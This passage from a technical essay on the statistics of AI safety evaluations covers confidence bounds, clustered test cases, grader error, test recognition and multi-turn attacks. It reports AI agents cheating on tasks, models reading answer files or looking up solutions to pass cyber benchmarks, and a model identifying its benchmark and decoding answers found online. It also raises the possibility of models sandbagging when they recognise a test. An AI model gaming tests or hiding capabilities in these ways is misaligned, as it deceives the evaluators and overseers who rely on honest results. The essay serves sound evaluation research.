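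Most templates are less uniform than that. Survey statisticians measure similarity within a source with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 1 if cases from one source always share an outcome and 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different sources. With m cases per source, the variance of the observed failure rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives an effective number of trials.

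Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ for two benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each grade-school maths template, and 0.037 for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The table applies those values to thirty clean trials.

| Sources × cases | ρ = 0.037 | ρ = 0.74 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
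| 30 × 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 15 × 2 | 9.8% | 16.0% | 18.1% |
| 6 × 5 | 10.8% | 32.7% | 39.3% |
| 3 × 10 | 12.5% | 53.5% | 63.2% |

The two middle columns are approximations, because the design effect describes variance, while a certificate depends on the chance of observing no failures. For ρ = 0.74, the least favourable pattern of failures gives a bound of 32.4% with six templates, slightly lower than the table's value, and 55.9% with three, which is higher than the table's value.

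Qiu mainly asked whether a team can predict the loss of precision before it runs an evaluation. When 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from ten templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. A pilot on 15 other questions predicted a 3.49-fold increase in the standard deviation, and the measured increase on held-out questions was 3.52-fold. On SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Using the results of only three earlier systems gave nearly as accurate a prediction.

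A red team that has already run older models on its templates can therefore estimate ρ without new trials. The estimate may not fit the new model, though, since ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across SWE-bench systems. If the older models never failed, their results contain no information about ρ.

The safest plan is to take each of the thirty cases from a different source. Adding more cases from the same sources helps little when ρ is high. Qiu calculates that, with ρ = 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

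Corrections computed from the test results alone don't work with so few sources. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal-approximation intervals had the wrong coverage on small clustered datasets, even with standard errors adjusted for clustering. After a run with no failures, both the adjusted and ordinary standard errors are zero. Qiu also tried resampling whole repositories, but when all forty tasks came from one repository, the resulting intervals never contained the true score.

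### Many runs of a few scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval for Opus from 1.2% to 7.8%.

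As with the 12 runs on Zero Energy, repeated runs of one scenario are weak evidence about a new one. If the 25 scenarios were independent random draws from a larger population, the Chernoff bound would apply with n = 25, because each scenario's cheating rate is a score between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the average cheating rate in new scenarios would be 14.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 21.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. If scenarios in the same environment tend to produce similar results, the effective number of trials may be closer to 11, and the limit would then be 23.8% even for a model that never cheated in the tests.

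Gray Swan's narrower interval may still be right for the 25 scenarios it tested. Qiu similarly found that forty tasks from eight of the ten eligible SWE-bench repositories gave a slightly more precise score than forty random tasks, because the sample covered most of the eligible repositories. But Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random, so extending the result to other situations requires an argument that the scenarios are typical.

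### Failures the grader misses

Suppose the grader catches a share s of all failures. A trial then ends in a recorded failure with probability at least s times p, so an upper limit U on the rate of recorded failures gives

> p ≤ U / s.

With s = 0.8, thirty trials without a recorded failure give a limit of 11.9% instead of 9.5%, and one recorded failure gives 18.6% instead of 14.9%. False alarms only add to the recorded failures, so the limit remains valid but is higher than necessary. Each flagged case is therefore worth having a person check.

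The developer also has to estimate s, usually by running the grader on answers already known to be failures. One simple method splits the 5% error probability equally between the upper bound on the rate of recorded failures and a lower bound on s. After thirty trials with no recorded failures, the bound on the recorded rate is 11.6%, and the bound on p depends on how many known failures the developer used to check the grader.

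| Known failures caught | Lower limit on s | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% | 26.1% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% | 17.5% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% | 15.2% |

These figures assume that the known failures are typical. AISI used a language model to monitor its evaluations for cheating, and used examples people had found by hand to estimate the share the monitor missed. Cheating that a person can spot is probably also easier for a monitor to spot, so this method may underestimate that share. AISI treats its cheating figures as lower-bound estimates. With only thirty trials, having experts read every transcript is often simpler, though experts also miss failures.

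Choosing between configurations makes grader error more dangerous. Suppose two filter prompts both let through 10% of attacks, and the grader catches every failure of the first prompt but none of the second's, perhaps because the harmful answers the second lets through are all politely worded. The second prompt always gets a clean record, so the team ships it. On average the grader catches half of all failures, but s is zero for the prompt the team ships. An Occam or PAC-Bayes bound therefore needs a value of s that holds for every configuration the team might select, whereas a bound for a configuration fixed in advance needs only the value for that configuration.

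In dangerous-capability tests, scoring errors can also go the other way. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from files in the test system. A cheated pass doesn't show whether the model has the skill, since the model might have solved the task honestly if forced to. For an upper limit on capability, the cautious choice is to count cheated passes as successes or to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

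### Requests that differ from the test

A certificate covers the distribution of cases in the test, and Kaur's conditions for a valid evaluation include that this distribution matches deployment. A developer can sometimes correct for a known mismatch. If no kind of request is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment failure rate is at most M times p, because each kind's contribution to the failure rate grows by a factor of at most M.

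For example, suppose the generator produces ten kinds of attack equally often, but after release one kind makes up 30% of attacks and the others become rarer. Then M is 3, and the 9.5% limit becomes 28.5%. If every attacker uses the same kind, M is 10 and the limit is 95%. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that works, attackers tend to send little else, even if the model fails on only a small share of the generator's attacks.

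A team that knows exactly how both its test cases and its deployment inputs are distributed can instead weight its results, as it would with adaptively chosen cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for a model's outputs, using the probabilities a language model assigns to everything it writes to compute the weights. Nobody has comparable probabilities for what users and attackers will type.

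Red-team cases are usually harder than ordinary use. If ordinary requests are no more likely to cause a harmful answer than the average red-team case, the 9.5% limit also applies to ordinary requests, though their true failure rate is probably far lower. This assumption is reasonable for many harms but can fail. A model trained to resist familiar jailbreaks might refuse all thirty red-team requests and still give dangerous advice to a parent who asks about a medicine dose.

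It is better to test attacks and ordinary requests separately. Suppose attacks make up 1% of requests, and the model passes thirty attacks and 3,000 ordinary prompts without a failure. With half the error probability assigned to each test, the upper limits on the failure rate are 11.6% for attacks and 0.12% for ordinary requests. The limit for all traffic is then about 0.24%. A developer should publish both this overall limit and the 11.6% limit for attacks, because the overall limit is much lower and an attacker's victims can learn very little from it.

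Determined attackers pose a harder test than the red team did if they can do things the red team did not. Researchers at Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could adapt over several turns, the range was 7.89% to 88.30%. A certificate from thirty single prompts therefore does not cover an attacker who can hold a conversation, and no general factor converts one rate into the other.

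### Weak elicitation and recognised tests

Test results also depend on how well the testers elicit the model's capabilities. If their methods produce a dangerous capability only half as often as a skilled user's would, the correct bound is twice the published one. This correction has the same form as the one for grader error, but it is harder to estimate because a team can check a grader on known failures and has no similar list of capabilities that nobody has elicited.

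Kouremetis's study shows how much prompt wording can matter. Telling the same models to solve the same tasks legitimately, with increasingly explicit warnings, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The instructions increased cheating in four models, and eight still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt. A bound on cheating under one of these prompts does not apply to a customer who writes a different prompt.

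A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes Anthropic's March 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. This raised its score, but a model that recognised a safety test might instead hide what it can do or behave better than usual. The Opus 4.6 case is evidence that models can identify tests, but not that they hide capabilities when they do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the related problem that when AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

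If a model recognised each trial as a test independently with probability r, and always behaved safely when it did, the developer could divide the bound by 1 − r. At r = 50%, thirty clean trials would give a bound of 19%. But the thirty trials probably share the same software, formatting and style of request, so the model is likely to recognise all of them or none. Suppose the model can recognise one in ten test set-ups. Even a very unsafe model would then get a clean record at least 10% of the time, however many trials the developer runs, so no certificate at 95% confidence is possible.

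Kaur makes a general version of this argument. If the model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single policy in response, every result depends on that one decision. This limits how much information the results can provide together, no matter how many trials of the same kind are run. Varying the test set-up or building trials from real user sessions might help, since both make it less likely that one clue exposes the whole test.

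### From one use to many

Suppose the per-trial limit does apply to deployment. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in T uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. The table shows this chance at three upper limits on p.

| Limit per use | Clean trials behind it | 10 uses | 100 uses | 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 30 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
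| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in T independent uses is at most 5%, a developer needs about 58.4 × T trials with no failures. That is 59 trials for a single use, which is already more than thirty, and roughly 58,400 for 1,000 uses.

Uses are rarely independent, and *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, gives two bounds that don't assume independence. The chance of at least one failure in T turns is at most the sum of the turns' failure probabilities. If every turn has at least probability p_min of failing, whatever happened before, the chance is also at least 1 − (1 − p_min)ᵀ. With an average failure rate of 9.5% over ten uses, the chance of at least one failure can therefore be as high as 95%, if at most one of the ten uses ever fails. It can be as low as 9.5%, if either all ten uses fail or none does. If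 the uses were independent, it would be 63%.

Published rates per attempt need the same conversion. Gray Swan's benchmark of safeguards against chemical misuse reports a 1.4% chance that a single attack attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds. Fifty independent attempts at that rate would have a 51% chance of at least one success.

Real attackers' attempts are far from independent. In one tally from Gray Swan's public red-teaming contests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model's safeguards. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 100 would succeed at least once with 94% probability, and participants sent more than 1,200 on average. Yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some participants may have sent very few messages, but the successes were clearly concentrated among people who had found something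 that worked. The independence formula therefore overestimates the risk from a typical participant and underestimates the risk from the most skilled, whose success rate is well above average.

If a system draws its configuration at random, the risk over many attempts also depends on how often it draws. For example, a system might choose between two equally likely filter prompts, one that never fails and one that fails on 20% of attempts. The probability that at least one of ten attempts gets past the filter is 65% if the system draws a new prompt for each attempt, and 45% if it draws one prompt and keeps it. The PAC-Bayes bound on the average failure rate is the same in both cases.

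### Whole conversations as trials

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate per turn may miss harm that builds up over a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which each reply is acceptable but the replies together are not. Someone might collect the parts of a dangerous procedure through a series of harmless-looking questions. A grader that reads each reply separately will record no failures, so its s for this kind of harm is zero.

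Combining single-turn bounds into a bound for the whole conversation also gives a poor result. If each turn is safe with probability at least 90.5%, multiplying over ten turns guarantees only about a 37% chance that all ten are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this kind of product by grouping similar conversation states into modes, treating turns within a mode and moves between modes separately, and taking the worst possible route. But it starts from a per-turn bound that holds in every conversation state, and thirty random trials bound only an average over states.

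The simpler solution is to count each whole conversation as one trial, as Kaur does, and apply the binomial tail bound to independently sampled conversations. Thirty conversations without a failure give an upper limit of 9.5% on the chance that a new conversation contains one. This bound holds however the turns within a conversation depend on one another.

Counting conversations instead of turns does not weaken the team's bound. Thirty clean conversations of ten turns each contain 300 turns. If those turns were independent trials, the limit per turn would be 0.99%. The limit for a ten-turn conversation would then be 1 − (1 − 0.0099)¹⁰, which is again 9.5%.

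Wang and colleagues have used this method to certify language models. They build a graph of questions that might lead to catastrophic answers, link questions of similar meaning, and sample conversations by moving at random from question to question. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, binomial confidence intervals on the sampled conversations then bound the probability of a catastrophic response. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for such tests. The user writes a program describing the distribution of cases, and the system draws independent samples from that distribution and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound.

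The certificate covers only the distribution that someone has written down. An attacker who reads each answer before choosing the next question may do much better than a random walk through a fixed graph. *Estimating Tail Risks* has the same difficulty, and says that extending its method to several turns would require a model of how users respond. A team could have a second language model play the attacker and restart it for each conversation, but the bound would then apply only to that attacker.

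### When failed attempts leave progress behind

An attacker with many attempts may not have to start again after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much this matters for the four-milestone task in which an AI agent failed all ten runs from each prepared starting point. Those forty runs bounded the chance of one complete success at about one in 16,600, with 97.5% confidence. The researchers work out how many attempts, each a try at one milestone, the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%.

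If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can start in B − 3 places, and the probability of a run starting at any given place is at most one in 16,600. The sum of these probabilities stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof, which accounts for overlaps that this sum ignores, raises the limit to 185.

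If the agent keeps every milestone it passes, it needs only four successes among all its attempts. In the least favourable case consistent with the forty runs, its success rate is 8.8% at every milestone, and the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same test record therefore covers only 10 attempts under this rule, compared with 169 under the other.

The gap widens with the number of attempts. To certify that the chance of completing a four-milestone task stays below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failed runs if every failure resets progress, but about 16 million if progress is kept. Many real tasks fall between the two. An intruder who has stolen a password still has it after the next step fails, but may lose a connection that took several steps to set up. Where checkpoints save progress, a model given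 many attempts is almost certain to complete some short stretches of the task. Evaluators should then divide their runs equally among the milestones in the stretches it is still unlikely to complete, because testing the easy stretches adds almost nothing to the certificate.

These figures depend on the same untested assumption as the 1-in-16,600 figure, that earlier events never raise the agent's chance of passing a milestone above its chance in the test. Over a long campaign, an agent that learns from its failed attempts or finds a route around a milestone violates this assumption. If passing one milestone can make the others certain, the forty failed runs give an upper bound of 8.8% on the chance of completing the whole task, even for a single try.
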